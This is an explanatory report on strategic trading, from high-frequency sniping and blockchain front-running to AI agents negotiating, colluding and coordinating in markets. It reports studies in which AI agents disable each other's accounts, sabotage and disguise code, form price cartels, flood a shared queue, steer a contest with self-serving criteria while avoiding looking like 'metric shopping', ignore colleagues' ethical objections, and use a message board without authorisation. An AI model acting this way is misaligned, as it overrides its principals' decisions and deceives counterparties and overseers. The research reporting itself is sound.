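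Traders call this *sniping*, and economists call it *latency arbitrage*, which *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (2026) defines as profit from acting before prices across the market adjust. It needs no private information, since all ten firms saw the same news.

Market makers recover these losses from investors through the spread. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, derived how wide the spread has to be. If h is half the spread and J is the size of a jump in value, market makers break even when

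(investors per hour) × h = (jumps per hour) × (chance that J exceeds h) × (average of J − h when it does)

If three investors trade for every jump and every jump is 4p, then h is 1p, because 3 × 1p equals 4p − 1p. The formula counts a loss for the market maker on every jump, even though the market maker sometimes cancels its quotes in time, because a firm that makes the market gives up its chance to snipe.

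In the example, investors pay £30 per jump and the ten firms share it. The market maker collects £30 and loses £27 on average. Each of the nine snipers has one chance in ten of winning £30. Every firm therefore earns £3 per jump on average, and if keeping up with the others costs each firm £3 per jump, all the money investors paid is spent on speed.

### Why every firm buys speed

Suppose that only two firms compete for stale quotes worth £100 a day, and that faster equipment costs £30 a day. The table gives one firm's daily profit.

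| This firm's choice | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay slow | £50 | £0 |
| Buy speed | £70 | £20 |

Each firm earns more by buying speed, whatever its rival does, so both buy it and earn £20 each instead of £50. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The firms would save £30 each by agreeing to stop, but investors would gain nothing, because two slow firms would still take £100 a day from stale quotes.

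In 2010, Spread Networks spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish (2023) writes in *Viewpoint* that faster links soon made it obsolete. Budish and colleagues also studied price gaps between futures on the S&P 500 share index and a fund tracking the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit from each gap stayed about the same. Faster equipment changed who made the profit but did not reduce the total available, which they estimated at roughly $75 million a year for this pair.

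### Races on the London Stock Exchange

It was hard to measure such races because ordinary market data leave out the losers. An attempt to snipe or cancel that comes too late changes nothing in the order book. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained all messages sent to and from the London exchange over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including the failed ones. For shares in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, they found that:

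- the average share had 537 races a day, about one a minute
- the winner's most common margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second
- about 22% of trading volume took place in races
- the average race was worth about £2

Six firms won 82% of the races. The margins were so small that in about 4% of races the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

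The cost to an individual investor is tiny. Aquilina and colleagues estimate it at 0.53 hundredths of a percent of trading outside the races, or 53p on a £10,000 trade. But the average spread was only slightly more than 3 hundredths of a percent, so removing the races could cut it by 17%. They estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide in shares alone. Budish points out that this makes reform difficult, because a few firms have billions to defend and no investor will campaign over such a small loss.

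The worldwide figure is extrapolated from data for one exchange in 2015. The share of trading volume also depends on how a race is defined, and rises to 44% if messages up to 3 milliseconds apart can count as part of the same race. The finding that races are common is more certain, because it is based on direct records of firms' failed attempts.

### Batch auctions and the objections to them

Budish and colleagues blame the exchange's rules rather than the trading firms. They propose *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price.

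This helps in two ways. First, it makes small speed advantages matter less often. If one firm is 0.1 milliseconds faster than another, its lead matters for every piece of news in a continuous market. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, it matters only when news arrives so close to the auction that the faster firm has time to react and the slower one doesn't, which happens about one time in a thousand. Second, if several fast firms catch a stale offer at £10.01, they have to outbid each other for it. The auction price rises to about £10.04, and the market maker gets what the shares are worth.

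The main objection to batch auctions is that nobody can trade between them, so no new price can form until the next one. Aldridge cites work by Songzi Du and Haoxiang Zhu showing that when news arrives unpredictably, the best trading frequency is much higher than the frequency of the news. In Aldridge's simulation, traders gained 52% more in total on an ordinary exchange than with batch auctions, partly because batching makes urgent traders wait. That result depends on how much traders lose by waiting, and few investors would pay much to avoid a delay of a twentieth of a second. Aldridge also works for a company developing a rival design, a market that hides its orders, which came first in the simulation.

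In March 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared Taiwan's 100 largest companies with companies in South Korea, where the trading system had not changed. After the switch, market makers in Taiwan lost more to better-informed or faster traders. Trading costs rose for the busiest shares and hardly changed for the less active ones. Trading volume increased, and measures of price accuracy gave mixed results.

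A 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, summarised by Aldridge, found that the switch improved liquidity and price efficiency for small and medium-sized companies, although individual investors in smaller shares lost more. These results are compatible if batching helps busy shares, where races are common, and hurts thinly traded ones, where every trade carries useful information. Neither study tests the proposal closely, because Taiwan's auctions lasted five seconds rather than a tenth of a second, and the switch coincided with the start of the pandemic.

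Citadel Securities, a large market maker, also has a stake in the debate. Its *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) warns that batching could reduce volume and widen spreads. The paper also notes that 19 of the world's 20 largest stock markets already traded continuously before Taiwan switched to continuous trading.

Exchanges have little reason to change this. According to Budish, American stock exchanges charge only about a hundredth of a cent per share for trading but earn more than $1 billion a year by selling fast connections and data. An exchange that introduced batch auctions would attract business at first, but its rivals would then copy it. Competition would eliminate the profit, and all of them would lose their income from speed. Budish suggests that regulators might only have to push one exchange to go first.

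Europe has periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. In 2019 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, found that traders had tied 99.9% of orders in these auctions to prices set elsewhere, so the auctions mostly used existing prices instead of forming their own. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) reports that the auctions have since gained business from continuous trading and that ESMA asked for new evidence on them in April 2026.

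### Front-running on public blockchains

On a public blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers, a program can react to somebody else's trade before it takes place. This is called *front-running*. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. Before they are added, transactions normally wait in a queue that anybody can read. A specialist called a *builder* decides which ones go into the block and in what order, and traders can pay for a better position.

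Many trades on Ethereum don't go through an order book. A trader exchanges one currency for another with a pool, which sets the price by a fixed rule, usually

(dollars in the pool) × (tokens in the pool) = constant

Suppose a pool holds $1,000,000 and 1,000 tokens, so a token costs about $1,000. A trader wants to spend $50,000, which without interference would buy 47.62 tokens and leave $1,050,000 and 952.38 tokens in the pool. Because the price might move before the trade goes through, the order accepts as few as 45 tokens. A bot reads the order in the queue and places one trade just before it and another just after, which traders call a *sandwich attack*. The table leaves out fees.

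| Step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Bot buys 28.55 tokens for $29,389 | 1,029,389 | 971.45 |
| Trader buys 45 tokens for $50,000 | 1,079,389 | 926.45 |
| Bot sells 28.55 tokens for $32,269 | 1,047,120 | 955 |

The bot makes $2,880, and the trader pays $1,111 a token instead of $1,050. The bot chose the size of its purchase so that the trader would get exactly 45 tokens, the minimum the trader had set. That minimum works like a published reservation price. If the trader had set the minimum at 47 tokens, the bot could have made only $682.

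Many bots can spot the same opportunity, so they bid against each other for the position in front of the trade. Daian and colleagues (2019), in *Flash Boys 2.0*, first documented these contests and named them "priority gas auctions", because Ethereum's transaction fees are called gas. Competition can push the bids close to the full $2,880, and most of the money then goes to whoever controls the order of transactions. Daian and colleagues warned that this could threaten the ledger, because a large enough opportunity in an old block would make it profitable to rewrite that block.

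Ethereum's 12-second blocks resemble batch auctions, but the trades in a block don't share a single price. They go through one after another, and each moves the price for the next. Several proposals in Aldridge's survey would give all trades in a block the same price. A bot that buys and sells within a block would then do both at that price and earn nothing. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) models a faster version, with trading every second within each 12-second period.

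Traders can also protect themselves by setting a tighter minimum, which makes an attack less profitable but means the trade will fail more often when the price moves for reasons unrelated to an attack. Or they can send the order privately to a builder instead of putting it in the public queue, but then they have to trust the builder. Protection matters most for large orders. A 2025 study by Adams and colleagues, also in Aldridge's survey, found that transaction fees make up most of the cost of small trades, while price movements make up most of the cost of large ones.

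### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by the futures regulator, the CFTC, and the securities regulator, the SEC. Investors were already nervous about European debt when one large firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth more than $4 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

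That rule created a feedback loop. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute without the program, and the program starts by selling 900. If high-speed traders pass these around until each has changed hands five times, this adds 4,500 to the volume. With the volume now at 14,500, the program sells 1,305 contracts in the next minute, and its sales keep rising towards about 1,640 a minute. If each contract changed hands twelve times, the program's sales would rise without limit.

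High-speed traders passed E-Mini contracts around in what regulators called a "hot potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their own holdings, according to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Orders to buy had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

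This loop did not require anyone to plan a crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used records that identified each trader and found that the fastest traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. These traders normally hold few contracts and sell them quickly, which becomes dangerous only when no other buyers are waiting. Bart Chilton, then a member of the CFTC, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". He also described how traders who profit from price differences spread the disruption to other markets within minutes.

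At least one trader was also deceiving others that day. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house in west London, with *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Large false sell orders make others expect the price to fall, much as an invented rival offer makes a buyer expect to lose the car. Sarao's orders may have made the market more fragile, but he had switched off his spoofing program a few minutes before the steepest fall, so spoofing alone can't explain the crash.

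Spoofing and chain reactions need different remedies. Punishing spoofers discourages spoofing, but it would not have stopped a legal sales program from reacting to its own effect on trading volume. Stopping that required either a trading pause by the exchange or a rule at the firm to stop selling when the price fell too far.

### Programs that learn to hold back

Traders with good information can also gain by competing less. Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at $10 is really worth $12, and each 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 10 cents. Both pay the final price.

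| Purchases | Final price | First speculator's profit | Second speculator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,667 shares each (competition) | $11.33 | $4,444 | $4,444 |
| 5,000 shares each (both hold back) | $11.00 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 7,500 and 5,000 shares | $11.25 | $5,625 | $3,750 |

A speculator who stops holding back gains $625 once. If the other speculator then goes back to competing, the retaliation condition for pricing programs also applies, and holding back is more profitable if the discount factor is at least 0.53. Holding back leaves other investors worse informed, because the price stops at $11.00, further from the true value of $12 than it would be under competition.

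*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaced such speculators with Q-learning programs in a simulated market. The programs earned more than they would have under competition, "without agreement, communication, or intent", and did so in two ways.

In some markets, the programs learned to retaliate by trading aggressively for a while after an unexpected price, which suggested that a rival, whose order they couldn't see, had traded too much. This worked only where prices revealed limited information and the speculators' information advantage was not too great. In other markets, the programs all gave up on large orders after a few unlucky losses, a learning error much like the "collusion by mistake" of pricing programs. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and it persisted even where prices were efficient.

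Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so programs without one can't be colluding. The objection fits the shared learning error, which is a failure to compete. It is weaker for retaliation, which economists usually call tacit collusion, though competition law defines collusion roughly as Brown does. Both effects come from simulations, and real traders face rivals with different software.

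Traders that run on the same language model could make this kind of shared error more common. Aldridge recalls a 1993 experiment by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder in which programs that bid at random, but never at a loss, achieved nearly the same efficiency as human traders, mostly because of the market's rules. A market that works well with such programs may still work badly with capable traders that run on one model, because the errors of identical models don't cancel out as random errors tend to. If 100 traders each misjudge a value by about $10 independently, their average is off by only about $1. If all 100 run on one model and make the same mistake, their average is still off by $10.

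### What carries over to negotiated trade

In negotiated trade, if buyers' agents have a first-proposal bias, a seller can gain by answering sooner instead of charging less. A buyer can solve this without changing the market by having its agent collect offers for ten minutes and then compare them, as in a small batch auction. However, sellers then have to keep their offers open for those ten minutes. If frost destroys a lettuce crop in the meantime, fast buyers' agents will accept every offer made at the old price, just as snipers take stale quotes. Sellers can protect themselves by making offers that expire sooner or by requiring a final confirmation, but both bring back some of the pressure to hurry.

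Sniping also depends on standardised products. A firm that buys a share 3p too cheaply can sell an identical one at once, but with a used folding bicycle it would have to find somebody who wants that particular bicycle. The risk of sniping is therefore higher for fuel, chemicals, computer parts and hotel rooms than for repairs or made-to-order goods, where agents may have to ask several questions before they know whether a price is low.

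Exchange traders usually don't know who they are trading with, so they can't refuse to deal with someone who sniped or spoofed them earlier. A supplier that negotiates with Walmart's agent knows whose agent it is and can remember how it behaved. This should discourage underhanded tactics between firms that deal with each other regularly, but it protects much less against an agent that writes from a throwaway address.

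Front-running may carry over more easily than sniping, because it only requires seeing an order early. A marketplace that hosts both sides' agents can read their messages. Suppose a buyer's agent tells the marketplace that it will pay up to $80 for a monitor, and a seller has just listed one for $60. A reseller owned by the marketplace could buy the monitor first and offer it to the buyer for $79. The buyer can reduce this risk by keeping the $80 limit out of the marketplace's systems, much as a blockchain trader can keep an order out of the public queue.

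Circuit breakers are harder to copy, because no single operator can pause thousands of private negotiations the way an exchange can pause a contract for everybody. Chain reactions can still happen. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers' programs on Amazon had pushed the price of a textbook on flies above $23 million. One program kept setting its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other kept setting its price at 1.2706 times the first's. Each round raised the price by nearly 27%, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds.

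The booksellers lost little, because nobody had to buy the book at that price. A purchasing agent told to keep a factory supplied might have paid several times the normal price before anyone noticed. Principals can create their own circuit breakers by limiting what an agent may pay or charge without asking for approval. With a starting price of $100, a $500 limit in either bookseller's program would have stopped the spiral by about the seventh round.

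## Groups of agents coordinated through shared interfaces

The two booksellers' programs affected each other's prices by accident, but agents can also be designed to act together. Because copying a program costs almost nothing, one firm can send thousands of agents into a market at once. A *swarm* is a group of agents that coordinate through shared interfaces, such as a message board, a task queue or a payment service.

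Some swarms have a single principal. A retailer might run 500 agents that each haggle with a different supplier and record what they learn in a common database. In others, the agents work for different principals, as when three hauliers' agents divide up deliveries through a shared exchange. The hauliers all gain from fuller lorries but disagree about who gets the profitable routes.

Agents that run on the same language model can seem coordinated when they are not. If 500 families' assistants all book the same hotel within a minute, the model may have given the same answer to the same question 500 times. One test is to cut the agents off from each other. Their behaviour should change if they were coordinating and stay the same if they only share a model.

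### How agents coordinate through an interface

An API (application programming interface) is a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. Agents can use a task market's API to follow the steps of the Contract Net Protocol and add a payment at the end. A firm's agent might post a leaflet for translation, accept the lowest of three bids and pay on delivery. Agents can also use bids to signal to their rivals. A translator's agent that always bids low for French and absurdly high for German signals that it wants to keep the French work, and its rivals can stop competing for it without anyone sending a message.

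The most widely used protocol for the payment step is x402, which *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. An agent asks a website for some data, and the site replies with its payment terms and the web's old "Payment Required" code. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer digital dollars. A separate company, called a facilitator, then records the transfer on a blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

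Inside one firm, the interface can be simpler. In a setup Anthropic describes, coding agents share a store of files, and each agent puts a "lock" on a task before starting so no other agent does the same work.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested how much coordination adds. A swarm of 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws and found 266 while processing 27 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). Agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. The swarm found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of those flaws were in code the lone agents had not been told to search. Within the code that both searched, the two methods did about equally well, so much of the gain probably came from letting the agents choose where to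 look.

### One bidder under several names

On an open interface, a second identity takes little more than a new email address, so one principal can pose as a group. *False-name bidding* means entering a market under several identities to gain what a single identity could not. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara studied it in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (2002), using the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which extends the second-price auction to several items. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total value according to the bids. Each winner then pays the loss it imposes on the other bidders, which is the value they would have received if it had not taken part minus the value they actually receive.

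Suppose two advertising slots are for sale. One bidder values the pair at 10 and a single slot at nothing, and another values the pair at 8. If both bid honestly, the first bidder wins and pays 8, because that is what the slots would have been worth to the second bidder, who would otherwise have won them.

Now the other bidder enters as "Anna" and "Boris", each bidding 10 for one slot. Their combined bid of 20 beats the rival's. Without Anna, the others could get at most 10, whether the rival takes both slots or Boris takes one. With Anna, the others still get 10, because Boris wins his slot. Anna therefore pays 10 − 10 = 0, and by the same calculation so does Boris. The bidder gets both slots for nothing, even though the rival values them more, and the seller loses 8.

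A bid under either name can lower the other name's price but not its own. If the bidder bids b under both names, where b is between 5 and 10, each name is charged 10 − b. Bidding 6 under each name costs 8 in total, and the bidder gains nothing. Bidding 7 costs 6 in total, and bidding 10 costs nothing.

Bidding under false names can also lose money. If the rival values the pair at 18, Anna and Boris still win, but each pays 8, so the bidder pays 16 for slots worth 8. If a third party offers 9 for one slot, the bidder pays 9 for that slot under whichever name wins it. False names are therefore safest for a bidder that knows who else is bidding.

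Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction rule for several items can both always pick the most valuable allocation and make honest bidding under one name the best strategy. To follow their argument with numbers, suppose such a rule exists and a rival values a pair of items at 12.

- Two people who each want one item, at 7, should win, since 14 beats 12. Either would still win with a bid just above 5 and could then pay no more than that bid. The rule can't charge much more than 5 for an honest bid of 7, or the bidder would understate.
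- One person who values each item at 7 could pose as those two people. To prevent this, the rule must charge that person no more than about 10 for the pair.
- Somebody who values each item at 5.50 should lose, since 11 is less than 12. But by claiming 7 for each, this bidder wins the pair for about 10 and gains 1, so honesty isn't the best strategy after all.

*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* shows that a bidder can't gain from false names when the other bidders' combined valuation is *submodular*, which roughly means that an item adds less value the more items they already have. Anna and Boris succeeded because the rival wanted both slots or neither. So an auction of identical crates of lettuce is usually safe, but one for connecting flights may not be. Designers have since built auctions that resist false names in various settings, though these lose some efficiency.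 *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) considers the harder problem of a bidder that can withdraw some of its names after seeing the result.

### Agents that act alike because they share a model

In Anthropic's experiments, copies of one model often made the same choice from a huge number of options. When 30 agents started a programming project at the same time, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. Several agents that were free to write a short story about anything chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

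Identical choices cause problems when agents compete for something scarce. Suppose 100 agents each need a delivery slot, and two hauliers have 50 slots each. If every agent picks a haulier at random, an average of about four will find theirs full. If all 100 run on one model and prefer the same haulier, 50 will be turned away while the other haulier's lorries stand empty.

Anthropic saw a more extreme case when agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. The agents' shared model may explain why they all found the same tactic, but an agent that sent requests more slowly would have lost its place, so agents on different models might have flooded the queue too.

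Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell identical goods that cost each of them the same. With a private channel, the agents formed an explicit cartel, agreeing on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public board. Anthropic calls this collusion as well, but sellers of identical goods also end up charging the same price when they compete. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had reported how far those prices stayed above cost.

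Anthropic expects agents in real markets to vary more, because their owners give them different information and use different companies' models. How much more will depend on how many owners keep the default settings.

### One assistant company that bargains for thousands of buyers

Choudary (2026), in *Agents*, describes new assistants that search and eventually buy on a consumer's behalf, and notes that they could concentrate demand. If 10,000 households use assistants from one company, that company can bargain for all of them together, which may be useful buying power or a buyers' cartel.

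Suppose a broadband supplier charges $50 a month for a service that costs it $30, and 8,000 of the households subscribe. The assistant company threatens to move them all to a competitor and gets the price down to $40. The existing subscribers save $80,000 a month at the supplier's expense. Another 1,000 households, which value the service at about $45, then sign up, creating about $15,000 a month of new surplus.

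Now suppose the company buys lettuce from many small growers. The first crate costs $5 to grow, each further crate costs a cent more than the one before, and the households value every crate at $15.

| Who buys | Crates sold | Price | Buyers' gain | Growers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households compete | 1,000 | $15 | $0 | $5,000 |
| One company buys for all | 500 | $10 | $2,500 | $1,250 |

The company does best for its users by buying half as much, which pushes the price down. The households gain $2,500, the growers lose $3,750, and $1,250 of surplus disappears because nobody grows the other 500 crates. A practical test is therefore whether the group buys more than its members would have bought separately, which is true of broadband but not of lettuce.

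The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors also treat joint purchasing more leniently when suppliers know they are dealing with a group. If the assistant company instead ran 10,000 agents that posed as independent shoppers and all refused to pay more than $38, it would look more like the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement among buyers.

The company may also have to choose between its own users. Suppose two of them want the same flat and would pay $1,500 and $1,450 a month, while the best outsider would pay $1,200. Separate agents would bid the rent up to about $1,450. If the company puts forward only one user, it can get the flat for about $1,200. The landlord loses $250 a month, and the other user may never find out that the company held back their bid. The company could also hold back the higher bidder if the other user pays for a premium subscription.

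### One provider's model on both sides of a deal

Because a few companies supply most of the leading models, buyers' and sellers' agents will often run on the same one. Even if the provider keeps the two conversations separate, the shared model can affect the price. If buyers got the same shares of the gains from trade as in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, a used monitor worth $40 to the seller and $80 to the buyer would sell for $43.60 when both agents ran on Qwen3-Max and for $64.80 when both ran on GPT-5.2. A provider whose model handled most sales in a market could therefore shift a lot of money from sellers to buyers, or from buyers to sellers, by releasing an update.

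A shared model also makes an agent easier to predict. The seller can rehearse against its own copy of the model hundreds of times, learn which opening offers work best, and use them on the buyer's agent. The buyer can do the same, but a firm that sells monitors every day has more reason to do so.

The conflict of interest is sharper if the provider can see both sides' instructions, like a lawyer who acts for both parties. The provider could set the price to favour whichever customer pays it more. Or it could act as an honest broker, see that the buyer's maximum of $80 is above the seller's minimum of $40, and close the deal at $60 without any bluffing.

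A provider serving both sides could save time by brokering honestly between them, but buyers and sellers would still behave strategically. A buyer who expects the provider to split the difference can pay less by understating its limit. Principals would misstate their limits to their own agents, instead of the agents misstating them to each other. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that some worthwhile deals will still fail. Principals are safer if the provider keeps their conversations separate and cannot pass limits between them.

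### Agents with conflicting instructions on one project

Agents that run on the same model don't necessarily cooperate. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program on a shared machine, each in a different language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 of these episodes for each model it tested, each lasting up to four hours.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down the others' work, and disguised their code as somebody else's. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in.

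The agents often reached a truce by explaining their instructions to each other, removing the harmful code and asking for a human. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they agreed to a speed contest between the three languages instead. The agent working in Rust proposed criteria that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and abandoned their instructions.

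That contest settled the conflict, but two of the three principals lost a decision they might have wanted to make themselves. An agent that negotiates a settlement also needs to know which of its instructions it may give up. The experiment's design made conflict likely because all three agents had full control of the same machine and no result could satisfy them all. If only one agent had been allowed to install software, the other two would have had to ask, and much of the sabotage would have been impossible.

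### Teams that do better business and behave worse

Even agents with a shared goal can depart from their principal's standards when they work as a team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting assignments based on cases that American regulators had brought against companies. In the other two, agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which patients to treat for sepsis.

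One assignment asked how a bank could earn more from consumer loans. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered that predatory. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. In the summary by Shen and colleagues, a team running on the same model scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers in poor areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically.

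Shen and colleagues traced the difference to how the teams worked. A manager divided the job into parts, and an agent that only had to project revenue didn't consider whether the plan was fair. When agents raised objections, others ignored their emails or stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers approved work that conflicted with their own safer designs.

Refusals explain only part of the gap. A refusal gets a perfect ethics score and a poor business score, and single agents refused more often, but 78% of the difference in ethics remained after the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters also gave the single agents' proposals higher ethics scores, averaging 0.72 against 0.38 for the teams'. The ethics scores measure agreement with Anthropic's published principles for Claude. A language model graded both the ethics and the business value of the consulting proposals, so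 a high business score indicates a convincing plan rather than actual profit.

The gap also depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and almost vanished on the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no gap, partly because its single agents already scored low on ethics. All the models date from 2025, so the results are better evidence that teams need their own tests than that today's teams behave badly.

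A firm that splits a negotiation among several agents could run into the same problem. If it tells only the lead agent never to lie to suppliers, the agent that drafts the emails may never receive that rule. Repeating the rule in every agent's instructions is an easy precaution. Real systems have coordinated in ways their operators did not intend. For example, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) reports that agents in an AI company's internal tests used a message board without authorisation in July 2026.

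### Open agent networks in 2026

Outside laboratories, the best-documented network is Moltbook, a discussion site for agents that opened in January 2026. It soon claimed 1.5 million agents, but security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that about 185,000 agents had posted or commented by October. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 around the launch and then fell by more than 90%.

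It is hard to tell how much of this the agents did on their own. Their owners write files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people used agents to run spam campaigns. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that 62.8% of posts in a 60-day period were commands for handling crypto tokens.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. Most agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Gaps with an average of four hours and a standard deviation of one hour give 0.25. Li took values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting the agent. By that measure, 15.3% of the agents with enough posts looked autonomous and 54.8%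 looked human-influenced.

The second figure may be too high. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of the busiest agents and found irregular timing in 99, even though many acted more than once a minute, a rate that suggests automation. That analysis included comments, which Li left out because agents write them in reaction to others, so it weakens Li's estimate but doesn't refute it.

Markets where agents hire each other have also opened. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) covers one launched by a cryptocurrency exchange, and Lane's *Hagglebee* (2026) presents a board where agents post classified ads. These launches don't show that agents trade in the markets.

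Public registries give a better idea of how many agents are available for hire. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a system for registering and rating agents on blockchains. By mid-May 2026, it held about 173,000 registrations on three blockchains. Only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed a service, leaving about 12,000 agents that someone might hire. Many reviewers used false names, and the researchers flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as members of coordinated groups. Faking a rating typically cost less than six cents.

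Payments look more impressive at first. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments on a blockchain called Base in 30 days and interpreted them as a market in small, repeated services. Ling and colleagues traced where the money went. Over 280 days to June 2026, they found 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million:

| Where the payment went | Share of payments | Share of value |
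|---|---|---|
| Back to the payer, or around a closed group of accounts | 21% | 54% |
| To another account in a linked group | 64% | 17% |
| To an account outside any known group | 15% | 29% |

Three accounts made 27 million payments to themselves. Another operator made 31.6 million payments to its own hub, which returned 98% of the money to the account that had funded the payments. Some public rankings order services by number of payments, and these payments cost the operator almost nothing because facilitators paid the transaction fees. When the largest facilitator began charging in January 2026, the number of payments collapsed.

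Linked accounts don't prove deception, because a company that holds money for many customers' agents would also fund them from one account, and some of its internal transfers may pay for real services. Ling and colleagues therefore give only limits for genuine trade. At most $20.3 million could be genuine, and only $187,861, or about $670 a day, demonstrably went from outside a seller's known group to a service in the main public catalogue.

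Even the genuine payments involve little bargaining. Most sellers in the catalogue post a fixed price, which an agent can only pay or refuse. The 11 accounts that also offered a variable price earned at most $1,041 between them.

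## Market rules, negotiating norms and law that change the incentives

Well-designed ratings, payment checks, professional norms and the law can all discourage lying, though each works only against some kinds of strategic behaviour. Ratings fail to do so if they cost only a few cents to fake, because a seller who loses a good rating can buy another.

### When a reputation is worth more than a lie

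A seller that expects to trade again puts future business at risk when it lies. Lying pays only if

G > p × L

where G is the one-time gain from the lie, p is the chance that buyers find out, and L is the value of the future trade the seller would then lose.

Suppose a dealer sells one used monitor a week at a profit of $20, and could once earn an extra $30 by hiding a flickering screen. With a discount factor of 0.99 a week, the profit from all its future sales is worth $20 × 0.99 / 0.01 = $1,980 today.

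| Dealer's situation | Future trade at risk | Lying pays if the chance of discovery is |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to stay in business | $1,980 | below 1.5% |
| Will close after four more sales | about $80 | below about 38% |
| Can reopen under a new name after missing one sale | about $20 | anything up to 100% |

L was zero in the simulated market of Lei and colleagues, where bad ratings cost sellers no sales.

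A marketplace can raise L, the amount a liar loses when caught, by making it expensive to start under a new name. If every new seller had to leave a $500 deposit and lost it when caught lying, the dealer who can reopen after missing one sale would risk $520, and lying would be profitable only if the chance of discovery were below 5.8%. Honest newcomers would also have to put up the $500.

Ratings also do little about lies that buyers never discover. The buyer will notice a flickering screen, but will probably never learn that a dealer who claimed a minimum of $55 would have taken $40, so p is close to zero for bluffs about limits.

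### Penalising sellers without knowing the truth

Marketplaces often can't check sellers' claims. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (July 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues designed a penalty that relies only on complaints. They tested it on language models that wrote product listings in markets of 30 sellers, using catalogues from 3,350 real brands. Each agent saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true features. The researchers counted a feature as invented if it was missing from the product's full record, which the penalty never used.

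Complaints are an unreliable guide, because some misled buyers stay silent and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The penalty therefore ignores complaints up to a tolerance. Above it,

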